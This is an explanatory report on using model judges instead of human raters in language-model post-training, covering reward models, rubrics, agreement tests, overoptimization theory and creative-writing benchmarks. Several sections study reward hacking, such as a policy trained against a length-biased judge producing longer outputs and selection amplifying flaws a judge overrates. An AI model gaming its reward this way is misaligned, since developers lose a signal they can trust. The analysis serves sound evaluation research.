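# Human judgment and model judges in AI post-training: writing, humor, personality, safety, culture and long-term usefulness

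## How post-training is scored, and what replacing a human rater would mean

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, and post-training makes it answer questions, decline some requests and keep a recognizable tone. In part of this training, the model learns to imitate good examples. Another large part is reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy at this stage, writes several answers to a prompt, something gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

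A computer can calculate the reward in mathematics and programming, but not for a story, a joke or advice about a divorce, so developers have paid people to compare answers of these kinds. Language models now do much of this comparison. People disagree about whether models can take it over entirely, and the answer depends on which part of the raters' work they would replace.

### Three sources of reward

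One prompt is enough to show how the sources differ: "Write a short eulogy for a difficult father."

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to write, gives the usual rule, which compares the policy's answer ŷ with a known correct answer y:

$$R(\hat{y}, y) = 1 \text{ if the two are equivalent, and } -1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For code, a set of tests takes the place of the reference answer y. The eulogy has no y, because there is no reference eulogy that a good draft must be equivalent to, and a draft that reproduced another family's eulogy would be a bad one. A program can still check some features of the text. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a goldfish poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A program could similarly confirm that the eulogy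 stays under 250 words and contains the father's name, but a eulogy could pass both checks and still be unsuitable for the funeral.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around the missing answer by asking people to choose. A rater sees two outputs to the same prompt and says which is better, a pairwise comparison. Suppose one draft forgives the father everything, while the other mentions years of silence and then the winter night he drove four hours to mend a boiler. The rater picks the second. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score r. The standard version uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

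$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the boiler draft scores 1.2 and the forgiving draft 0.2, the model predicts that raters will choose the boiler draft about 73% of the time. As Lambert points out, the winner is only better than the alternative on the screen, and it may not be good. The single score also combines judgments from raters who had a difficult father and raters who did not. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste among the things the score compresses, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the rating page.

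Even in this classic form of RLHF, a reward model, not a person, scores the policy's eulogies during reinforcement learning. It extrapolates from judgments people made earlier about other texts. So replacing the human rater means replacing the human labels used to train the reward model.

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. In the simplest version, a developer pastes in both eulogies and asks which is better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Lambert describes as the earliest documented large-scale use of model-written data in RLHF, added written principles for the judge to apply. Early judges gave no explanation, and developers looked at whether the model put more probability on "A" or on "B". Current judges commonly write out their reasoning before choosing, which makes them generative reward models. These judges may still be trained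 on human choices. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) states that an off-the-shelf judge, used alone, may not agree with users, and for that reason describes fine-tuning a language model on users' preferences. The fine-tuned model matched Bradley–Terry reward models on familiar kinds of prompt and did better on unfamiliar ones.

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert gives one for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Of its ten items, five are hard rules, starting with "exactly five distinct artifacts", and five are looser principles, such as engaging language. The judge marks each item, and a formula combines the marks into a reward. A rubric for the eulogy might ask for one concrete memory, an honest acknowledgment that the man was hard to live with, and no invented reconciliation. Most of those items would be looser principles,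 so the judge would still have to use taste to mark them.

Rubrics help in some fields. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on medical and scientific questions and compared rubric scoring with judges that gave one overall rating. Their best rubric method did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But a medical rubric can list facts that an answer must contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, gives two reasons why writing resists simple checking: its quality is subjective, or a piece must meet many requirements at once. A list of criteria helps with multiple requirements, but it is much less clear that it deals with subjectivity.

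Reward models and model judges are both open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. If a judge gives slightly higher scores to writing with sensory detail, for example, the policy will learn to overuse it. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of rubric training, one of the judges gave higher rewards to longer responses, and the policy trained against it hit the length limit more often.

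### Why these domains are hard

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on what models can learn through reinforcement learning, lists five properties that make a task trainable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked. The domains in this report differ in which of these properties they lack.

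Scoring creative writing and taste fails at the first step because there is no agreed answer. Two careful readers with similar backgrounds can disagree about the same piece of writing.

Ratings of humor and cultural appropriateness depend on who the rater is. A joke about a priest or a remark about a mother-in-law can only be rated for a particular audience, and an average across audiences may not match the view of any of them. With borderline safety requests, raters also don't know who is asking. A question about fatal doses could be innocent from a nurse but dangerous from someone in despair, and raters differ in how they weigh the harm of refusing against the harm of answering.

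Whether advice is useful in the long term usually becomes fairly clear, but too late. The essay's example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. Career advice and tutoring have the same problem. Personality involves all of these difficulties to some degree. People differ over how much warmth they want from an assistant, and a manner they like in the first conversation may annoy them by the fortieth.

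*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports how much people agreed with each other on 20 datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, 0.38 on moral judgments of everyday conflicts, and only 0.20 on both irony and the safety of chatbot conversations. It was below 0.2 on most of the datasets that asked which of several generated outputs people preferred, though these were mainly images, video and speech. For pairs of written answers, it was 0.28. A model judge cannot be expected to match human verdicts very closely on tasks where people barely agree with each other.

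### Four things people supply

People contribute at least four separate things to post-training, though raters' verdicts get most of the attention. They judge outputs, for example by deciding which of two eulogies is better. They write criteria, such as a rule that a eulogy must not invent a reconciliation. They produce examples of good work, such as eulogies by a skilled writer. Finally, someone looks at how the model behaves and decides that it is fit to release.

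A model judge may take over one of these tasks and leave the rest unchanged. In Constitutional AI, a model gave the verdicts while people still wrote the principles. The *QUBRIC* experiment isolated the verdicts by keeping the rubrics fixed and changing the judge that applied them. Three judges of very different size and cost produced policies of similar quality. *QUBRIC*'s explanation is that how reliably a judge applies a given rubric matters more than its general ability. This is decent evidence that verdicts become cheap once good criteria exist, but weaker evidence about what people would think of the results, since another language model did the final grading.

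Models can also write the scoring criteria. Lambert reproduces a prompt that instructs a language model to write between 7 and 20 weighted criteria for a science question, based on a reference answer. Any human contribution is then limited to the reference answer and the instructions for writing rubrics. A eulogy has no reference answer, so a model writing the rubric must determine the purpose of a eulogy on its own.

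In *Lecture 7*, Lambert judges that model-written examples have largely won out over human ones, that the picture is mixed for preference labels, and that evaluation still needs people to ground it. Deciding whether to accept a model for release is part of evaluation. A model judge can produce the score that decision depends on, but a person has to have checked that the score tracks something worth having.

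### Two tests and a further question

Most claims that a judge can stand in for people rest on an agreement test, which asks whether the judge matches human verdicts on a fixed set of outputs. A raw percentage is hard to read, because people do not match each other perfectly either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a procedure. Say three people and a judge each compare the same 100 pairs of eulogies:

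1. Set the first rater aside. On each pair, see how well the judge matches the two remaining raters, and how well the first rater matches them.
2. Compute the share of pairs on which the judge does at least as well as the first rater, and the share on which the first rater does at least as well as the judge.
3. The judge beats that rater if its share is significantly larger than the rater's share minus a small allowance for the judge's cheapness (0.1 against crowd workers, 0.2 against experts).
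4. Repeat for the other raters. If the judge beats at least half of them, it may replace a human rater.

The procedure needs only three or more raters and roughly 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts that fall into categories, the best possible judge under this procedure always returns the majority view. If a third of readers find a eulogy's one joke offensive, that judge's verdict won't reflect their objection.

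Omar and colleagues extended the idea to data in which different people rated different items, as is normal in large rating projects. Their test draws three human verdicts per item and measures the panel's agreement, R_h. It then swaps one verdict for the judge's and measures again, giving R_m. With panels of three and the recommended settings, the judge passes if the data show with statistical confidence that

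$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h).$$

Where people agree at 0.60, a judge passes if the panel's agreement stays at 0.56 or higher with the judge on it. Across 18 models and the 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. Results varied widely by task, with every judge passing on restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness. On a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed at 0.90, even the best judge lowered the panel's agreement to 0.61.

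A pass can mean very little when human agreement is low, because even a judge that answers at random may pass. If people agree at only 0.05, putting a random judge on the panel reduces agreement to about zero in two of the three pairings. Average agreement falls to about 0.017, a loss of 0.033, and the judge passes because the formula allows a loss of 0.095. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, this happened only when human agreement was below 0.1, and they advise against running the test below 0.2. A judge that follows the larger of two groups also passed at high rates in their simulations, which confirms the worry about minorities. They offer a version that tests each group separately, for data that record who the raters were.

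The training test measures whether people find a policy's outputs better after it is trained against the judge. Unlike a fixed benchmark, it involves outputs that change as training goes on. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that a reward that is accurate on a fixed benchmark can fail once the policy drifts toward new kinds of answers, some of which the reward overrates. The study could check for this because its tasks had an answer key. Across 25,600 of the policy's samples per run, the average reward never rose above the true rate of correct answers. Eulogies have no answer key, so the only equivalent check is to have people read what the trained policy writes.

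A judge can also agree with people but provide a poor training signal. Many training methods learn from differences in reward among several answers to one prompt, so they learn nothing when the judge gives all of those answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts such ties separately from accuracy. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, predicted well how a reward model would do at picking the best of several finished answers, but results in RLHF training also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". For creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise measures agreement on pairs of human stories separately from agreement on a policy's evolving output.

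A judge that passes both tests once may still need new human input later. Lambert notes that preference data work best when they come from the current policy or a closely related model, since each model has its own habits. A judge trained on last year's comparisons has no data on how people react to this year's mannerisms. People's tastes also change. A phrase that seemed graceful in the first hundred eulogies is a cliché by the ten-thousandth, and a judge that nobody updates will keep rewarding it. A judge that needs new labels every few months makes human judgment cheaper, which is worth a lot, but does not replace it.

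### The two positions

Those who think model judges suffice can point out that human raters tire and contradict each other. Human ratings are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison in 2026 costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. The judge may also be more consistent than the raters, since Omar and colleagues found that the panel's agreement was higher with the judge than without it in 49 of the 71 passes they counted. A judge doesn't have to be right every time, because training averages over many scores, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. Judges also improve with each generation of models, while human labor costs about the same as before. DeepSeek has already moved in this direction, replacing conventional reward models for DeepSeek-V4 with a generative one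 and a minimal set of human annotations. On this view, people should write principles and audit results instead of rating thousands of outputs.

The opposing view is that the errors of people and of judges differ in kind. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, and model feedback is the reverse. Collecting enough labels averages out noise but not bias, and reinforcement learning tends to amplify bias, so a judge's slight preference for wistful endings can produce a model that writes no other kind. Agreement tests would miss this preference if it hardly showed in the fixed set. In the domains above, the aim is also to measure people's reactions, which a judge can only estimate from reactions it has already learned about. Developers' spending is indirect evidence for the same view. Leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage,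 and Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's rating projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Lambert expects that model feedback will never fully replace human data, but still tells newcomers to try model feedback first.

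## What theory says about the limits of a substitute judge

Part of this dispute is mathematical. One simple calculation makes model judges look better than their raw agreement figures do. Three other results limit either how far a judge can replace people or what a policy can learn from comparisons, whether people or models make them. Each result depends on assumptions, which are often the weak point when the task is writing or humor.

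### Noisy raters make a good judge look worse

Suppose that every pair of eulogies has a settled preference, the choice that careful readers would converge on. A rater picks it with probability p, a judge picks it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They give the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Two raters who are each right 85% of the time agree on only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. Now take a judge that agrees with one such rater 73% of the time, the figure that *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of paired stories from Reddit, gives for its strongest off-the-shelf judge. Solving for q gives

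$$q = \frac{A-(1-p)}{2p-1} = \frac{0.73-0.15}{0.70} \approx 0.83.$$

The judge is almost as accurate as the rater, even though the two disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with this rater only 85% of the time.

The estimate of the judge's accuracy is sensitive to p, the raters' own accuracy, which nobody observes directly. If the judge and raters agree 73% of the time, the judge's implied accuracy is 79% when raters are right 90% of the time and 96% when they are right 75% of the time.

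The assumption of independent mistakes matters even more. Model judges learn from human text and often from human ratings, so a confident but empty paragraph may fool both the judge and the rater. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy. If the rater is still 85% accurate and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.3, 73% agreement implies a judge accuracy of about 69%, compared with 83% if the errors were independent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that calibrating a judge on imperfect human labels measures its agreement with the annotator, not its correctness. The proposed correction requires known human error rates and judge errors that are independent of the annotator's, given the true answer.

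Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier judges from different companies on pairs with trusted labels. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The usual formula for the worth of n correlated judges is

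$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

which makes these three worth about 1.4 independent ones. Hard items could explain some of this clustering, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out about its own finding that 32 judges sometimes all contradicted the human answer. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, though, the correlation among frontier judges hardly moved on their main dataset. These figures describe errors that judges share with each other. How many they share with human raters is a separate question, and the agreement formula depends on that one.

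For taste, the deeper problem is that a settled preference may not exist. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer the eulogy with a joke and 40% always prefer the one without. Two random readers then agree 52% of the time, and the formula rates each of them as 60% accurate, although nobody has made a mistake. A judge that always picks the eulogy with the joke agrees with 60% of readers, and the formula gives it a perfect q of 1. The correction that keeps rater noise from lowering a judge's score therefore also counts the minority's preference as noise.

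### Selection finds what the judge overrates

An agreement test averages over ordinary outputs, while training and selection favor the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose 2% of a policy's eulogies invent a deathbed reconciliation, and the judge always scores such a draft above every clean one. A developer samples n drafts independently and keeps the top-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. The winner has the flaw unless all n drafts are clean:

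$$P(\text{flawed winner}) = 1-(1-0.02)^n.$$

This is 8% for the best of 4, 28% for the best of 16, and 73% for the best of 64. An agreement test would barely detect the problem, because only about 4% of random pairs contain a flawed draft. The judge could get all of those pairs wrong and lose only about four points of accuracy.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general result with the same expression. If a defect affects only the top share δ of a judge's scores, it can change the average quality of the output selected from n candidates by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. A defect in the top 1% hardly matters at n = 4, where about 4% of winners come from that group, but it can matter much more at n = 64, where about half do.

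Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an idealized version in which training multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If 2% of drafts are flawed at first and flawed drafts score 5λ higher than clean ones, their share rises to 75%.

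The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models. The small models' scores kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, they found that the gold score followed

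$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α measures the early gains and β the later damage. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels also reduced the damage. The formula for reinforcement learning implies that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels each time, adds βd log k to the final score. This is a theoretical reason to keep collecting human labels, though they derived it under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

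The policies and reward models in that study are tiny by current standards. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also used a gold model in place of a person, so it left out any gap between what raters mark and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar degradation in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

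More recent theory shows that the decline is not inevitable. If a judge's error is bell-shaped noise unrelated to quality, Gui and colleagues prove that more selection never hurts. If extreme errors are somewhat more common than a bell curve allows, the gains level off, but the winner stays better than a random draft. Only if extreme errors are far more common does a very high score eventually carry no information about quality, so that with enough drafts the winner is no better than a random one. If errors are largest on the worst outputs, the winner can be worse than random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the turn comes when scores for right and wrong answers both follow bell curves:

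$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The μ terms are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and the σ terms are their spreads. If correct answers average one point higher than wrong ones and have a spread of 1, the turn comes at about n = 7 when wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, and at about n = 270,000 when their spread is 1.2. The optimization method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of rewards, best-of-n avoids a severe form of this failure that can affect penalized reinforcement learning.

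The evidence from real reward models is fairly reassuring for model judges. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as the specialized measure the researchers had developed. But all five tasks had checkable answers. Nobody has done the same for where judges overrate eulogies, and the 2% in the example above is only an illustration.

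### How many human labels a judge can save

Even a developer who trusts a judge will want to estimate how often people would approve of the model's outputs. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed for this estimate.

In their setting, each output is either good or bad. People label a random sample of n outputs, and the judge labels those and many more. Averaging the judge's verdicts would carry over its bias, so the developer uses the doubly labeled outputs to estimate the bias and subtracts it. This method is known as prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method beats an optimally weighted version of it, and that the judge multiplies the worth of each human label by at most

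$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model itself succeeds. In that case τ is at most 2. A project that needed 1,000 human labels still needs 500, however many verdicts the judge adds.

If a strong model succeeds on 90% of prompts and the judge is wrong on 10%, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. A judge can also have a high agreement rate and still be useless. For this model, a judge that approved 90% of outputs at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no overall bias, but its verdicts would carry no information about which outputs were good.

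In practice the gain tends to be smaller than the cap. Dorner and colleagues tested judges of the GPT-4 generation on multiple-choice questions and on chatbot answers that experts had compared. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged a much weaker one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4, which in its simulations makes the effective sample roughly 1.5 times as large.

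For two evenly matched models, ρ is 2A − 1, so the formula gives τ = 1.27 for the judge with 73% agreement. With that judge, 1,000 human verdicts are as informative as about 1,270 without it. A judge that always found the settled preference would agree with an 85% rater 85% of the time, which gives τ = 1.96, so rater noise alone keeps the measurable benefit below a factor of two. A developer who knew that the judge was perfect would not need raters, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that human sampling remains important with real judges.

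These results cover measuring a model, not how many labels it takes to train one. Comparing a model before and after a round of training may be harder still. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, which leaves the judge little difference to detect. The cap of two no longer applies if the judge is better at judging than the model is at its task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four.

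### What comparisons leave out

The last limit applies to human raters as much as to model judges. A pairwise comparison records which output is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that lacking this information can make the results of training significantly worse, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

One of their examples translates easily into eulogies. Suppose a policy cannot tell three kinds of request apart, so it must use one style for all of them. The true quality of each style is:

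| Request | Joking | Solemn | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Second family | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Third family | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The plain style is the best choice overall, but joking wins four of its six comparisons with the other styles, while plain wins three and solemn wins two. Standard RLHF in effect counts these wins, so it picks joking, and the third family gets a worthless eulogy. If the plain scores were lowered to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, every comparison would come out the same, but joking would be the right choice. No training method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish these two cases.

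The general theorem treats post-training as learning which existing skill to apply to which request, in a model that receives far more kinds of request than it can distinguish. For any such model and any training method, there is some goal on which the trained model's performance falls short of the best achievable by a factor on the order of the square root of the number of skills. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no method that uses only comparisons can always select the most preferred model.

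These are worst-case results, so they don't show that ordinary preference training loses this much. Disagreement among raters can also help avoid part of the loss. If raters split evenly on close pairs and almost always agree on lopsided ones, the rate of disagreement shows how large the gap is between the two options. This works when choices follow the exponential Bradley–Terry formula, but Zhao and colleagues show that it can fail under another plausible formula, and developers cannot easily check which one their raters follow.

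A better fix is to collect a few graded scores. Zhao and colleagues, drawing on voting theory, note that collecting scores in proportion to the squared logarithm of the number of skills is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. Raters could, for example, flag especially bad outputs or say how strong a preference is. A model judge can produce graded scores at almost no cost, but its score of 0.8 for the plain eulogy is useful only if people would also find that eulogy nearly as good as the best one.

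### Judging may be easier than writing

Defenders of model judges have a good reply to the cap on label savings, which is that a judge need not write better than the model it judges. Most readers can recognize a moving eulogy without being able to write one. Dorner and colleagues allow for this, since their cap assumes that judging is not substantially easier than doing the task.

The best-controlled evidence concerns facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models from four open families. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it, and they could confirm it for longer when trained on unrelated material. But after a fact changed, they often confirmed both the old answer and the new one, so models can be too lenient when confirming answers. Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic judgment as a separate case because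 its results are hard to measure objectively.

The advantage of judging over writing seems likely to extend to taste, at least in part, and studies of fiction give some direct support. *LitBench* found in a human evaluation that a good judge could pick out better stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on its own judgments, and people then preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

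The reply is much weaker against the problem of selection. A judge can be far better at criticism than the policy is at writing and still overrate one rare flaw, and the best-of-64 example requires only that. Skill at judging also does not recover the information that comparisons leave out. The reply is stronger for applying criteria than for writing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that listing every acceptable answer is itself a form of production, so a model that judges single answers well may still write an incomplete list. Similarly, a rubric for eulogies is incomplete if its author forgets that some families want humor.

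### Evidence that would decide

The selection argument is the easiest to test. A developer could take one policy, let the judge pick the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 drafts, and have people compare the winners without knowing which is which. If human preference keeps rising through 256 drafts, the judge has no serious blind spot within that range. People need to read the winners rather than random drafts, because the 2% flaw would appear in about 73 of a hundred best-of-64 winners but only about two of a hundred random drafts. Because reinforcement learning changes the policy, people would have to repeat the test on successive versions during training.

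Having the same people rate the same pairs twice, a few weeks apart, could help separate noise from real differences in taste. A reader who reverses their own choice is noisy, while one who repeats it against the majority has a different preference. Only noise justifies correcting the judge's score upward. A careful panel could then spend more time rating the same pairs to show whether the judge and ordinary raters make mistakes on the same ones.

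Researchers could test whether judging is easier than writing by having a model choose among its own stories and having people, not another model, compare its choices with random ones. To measure what is lost by training only on comparisons, they would need to train one policy on comparisons alone and another on the same comparisons plus a few hundred graded scores. Readers would then grade both policies' outputs, paying most attention to the worst ones.

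## Creative writing and taste: model judges compared with readers and professional writers

Several research groups have shown people two pieces of writing, recorded which one they preferred, and checked how often a model judge makes the same choice. Random guessing would agree with people 50% of the time. Published results range from 8% to 94%, and much of the variation depends on who wrote the texts and whose choices the judge has to match.

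### Predicting votes on Reddit

*LitBench* infers readers' preferences from upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to prompts. Raw vote counts would mislead because earlier stories have more time to collect votes and lengthier stories tend to get more of them. The researchers therefore paired two stories only if the more popular one was posted later and the gap in votes was at least 25%. They then dropped pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one. This left 43,827 pairs for training reward models and 2,480 pairs, all from 2023 or later, for testing judges.

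Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was the best untrained judge and agreed with the votes 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%, GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 58%. Reward models trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78%, although the best of them had only 8 billion parameters.

A judge that scores 78% is good at predicting this forum's votes. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline. They also cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Three of the prompts they tried on untrained judges asked the judge to predict Reddit votes rather than give an opinion of the stories.

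The results were weaker for stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that the trained reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. As a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Telling the top of 64 stories from the bottom should be easier than ordering a random pair, so the drop from 78% is large. Stories by the same two models may differ less than stories by different people, which would make anyone's choice harder to predict. But a model in post-training also produces sets of similar stories, and the judge has to rank them.

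### When both texts are competent

A judge can do well on ordinary comparisons even if it cannot tell good prose from bad. Suppose that in 60% of pairs the worse text has an obvious fault, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction. A judge that always spots the fault and guesses on the remaining pairs will be right 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. On pairs without such faults, the same judge will be right only 50% of the time.

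*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses to writing requests. Two creative-writing instructors planned the requests in 51 categories, from science fiction to product reviews and eulogies. Twenty models wrote five responses to each request, and a filter removed the roughly 15% that had serious errors or ignored the request. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

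On these pairs, four standard reward models averaged 52.7% and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%. Standard reward models can score 95% on RewardBench, an older benchmark in which the losing answer often has an error of fact or safety, so most of their apparent judgment seems to have been error detection. (The English scores listed for two of the four are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake, so the 52.7% may be slightly off.) The headline figure for generative reward models is 81.8%, but that is the English score of a single model:

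| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
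| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | Prompted judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| o3 (high effort) | Prompted judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

*Beyond Correctness* attributes the 81.8% to the reasoning that the model writes out before its verdict, but something particular to that model's training is a more likely cause, though nobody has isolated it. Two sister models that also reason first scored between 50% and 63%, and among the prompted judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08). In *LitBench*, training a reward model to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. Length may also have helped. Despite the matching, the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so any judge with a slight preference for longer texts had an advantage. The medians were closer, at about 960 and 790.

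Scores also vary by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators on 80% of English poetry pairs but only 35% of English script pairs. Some of this is noise because, judging by the percentages, there were only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs. But 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on the scripts. Judges that couldn't tell good scripts from bad would score near 50%, so these may share a preference opposite to the annotators'. However, they all judged the same 23 or so pairs, so a few unusual ones could also produce this pattern.

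Newer judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a sample of the same pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58% and GLM-5.1 59%. Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller model, did better, with 64% when it reasoned first and 62% when it did not. A rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57% but did not help the other three models. Stronger models released since then might do better, but general ability has so far been a poor guide to accuracy on these pairs.

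### Model prose against human prose

Judges go wrong in a more regular way when a person wrote one of the texts and a model wrote the other.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 human stories from a WritingPrompts dataset and had five models write 100 more. Readers who did not know the source rated the two groups about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the model stories. A model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every model story a 5. Because it scored all the model stories the same, the judge would have been useless as a reward for creativity. Its scores for the human stories did vary, but their rank correlation with readers' scores was only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

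A judge's measured accuracy can therefore vary widely with the mix of human and model authors. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a widely used method of scoring stories with a language model. The method picked the preferred story in 94% of pairs where models had written both, but in only 54% of pairs where a person had written one. The 94% is far above any score on WritingPreferenceBench, perhaps because the *StoryAlign* pairs differed more clearly in quality.

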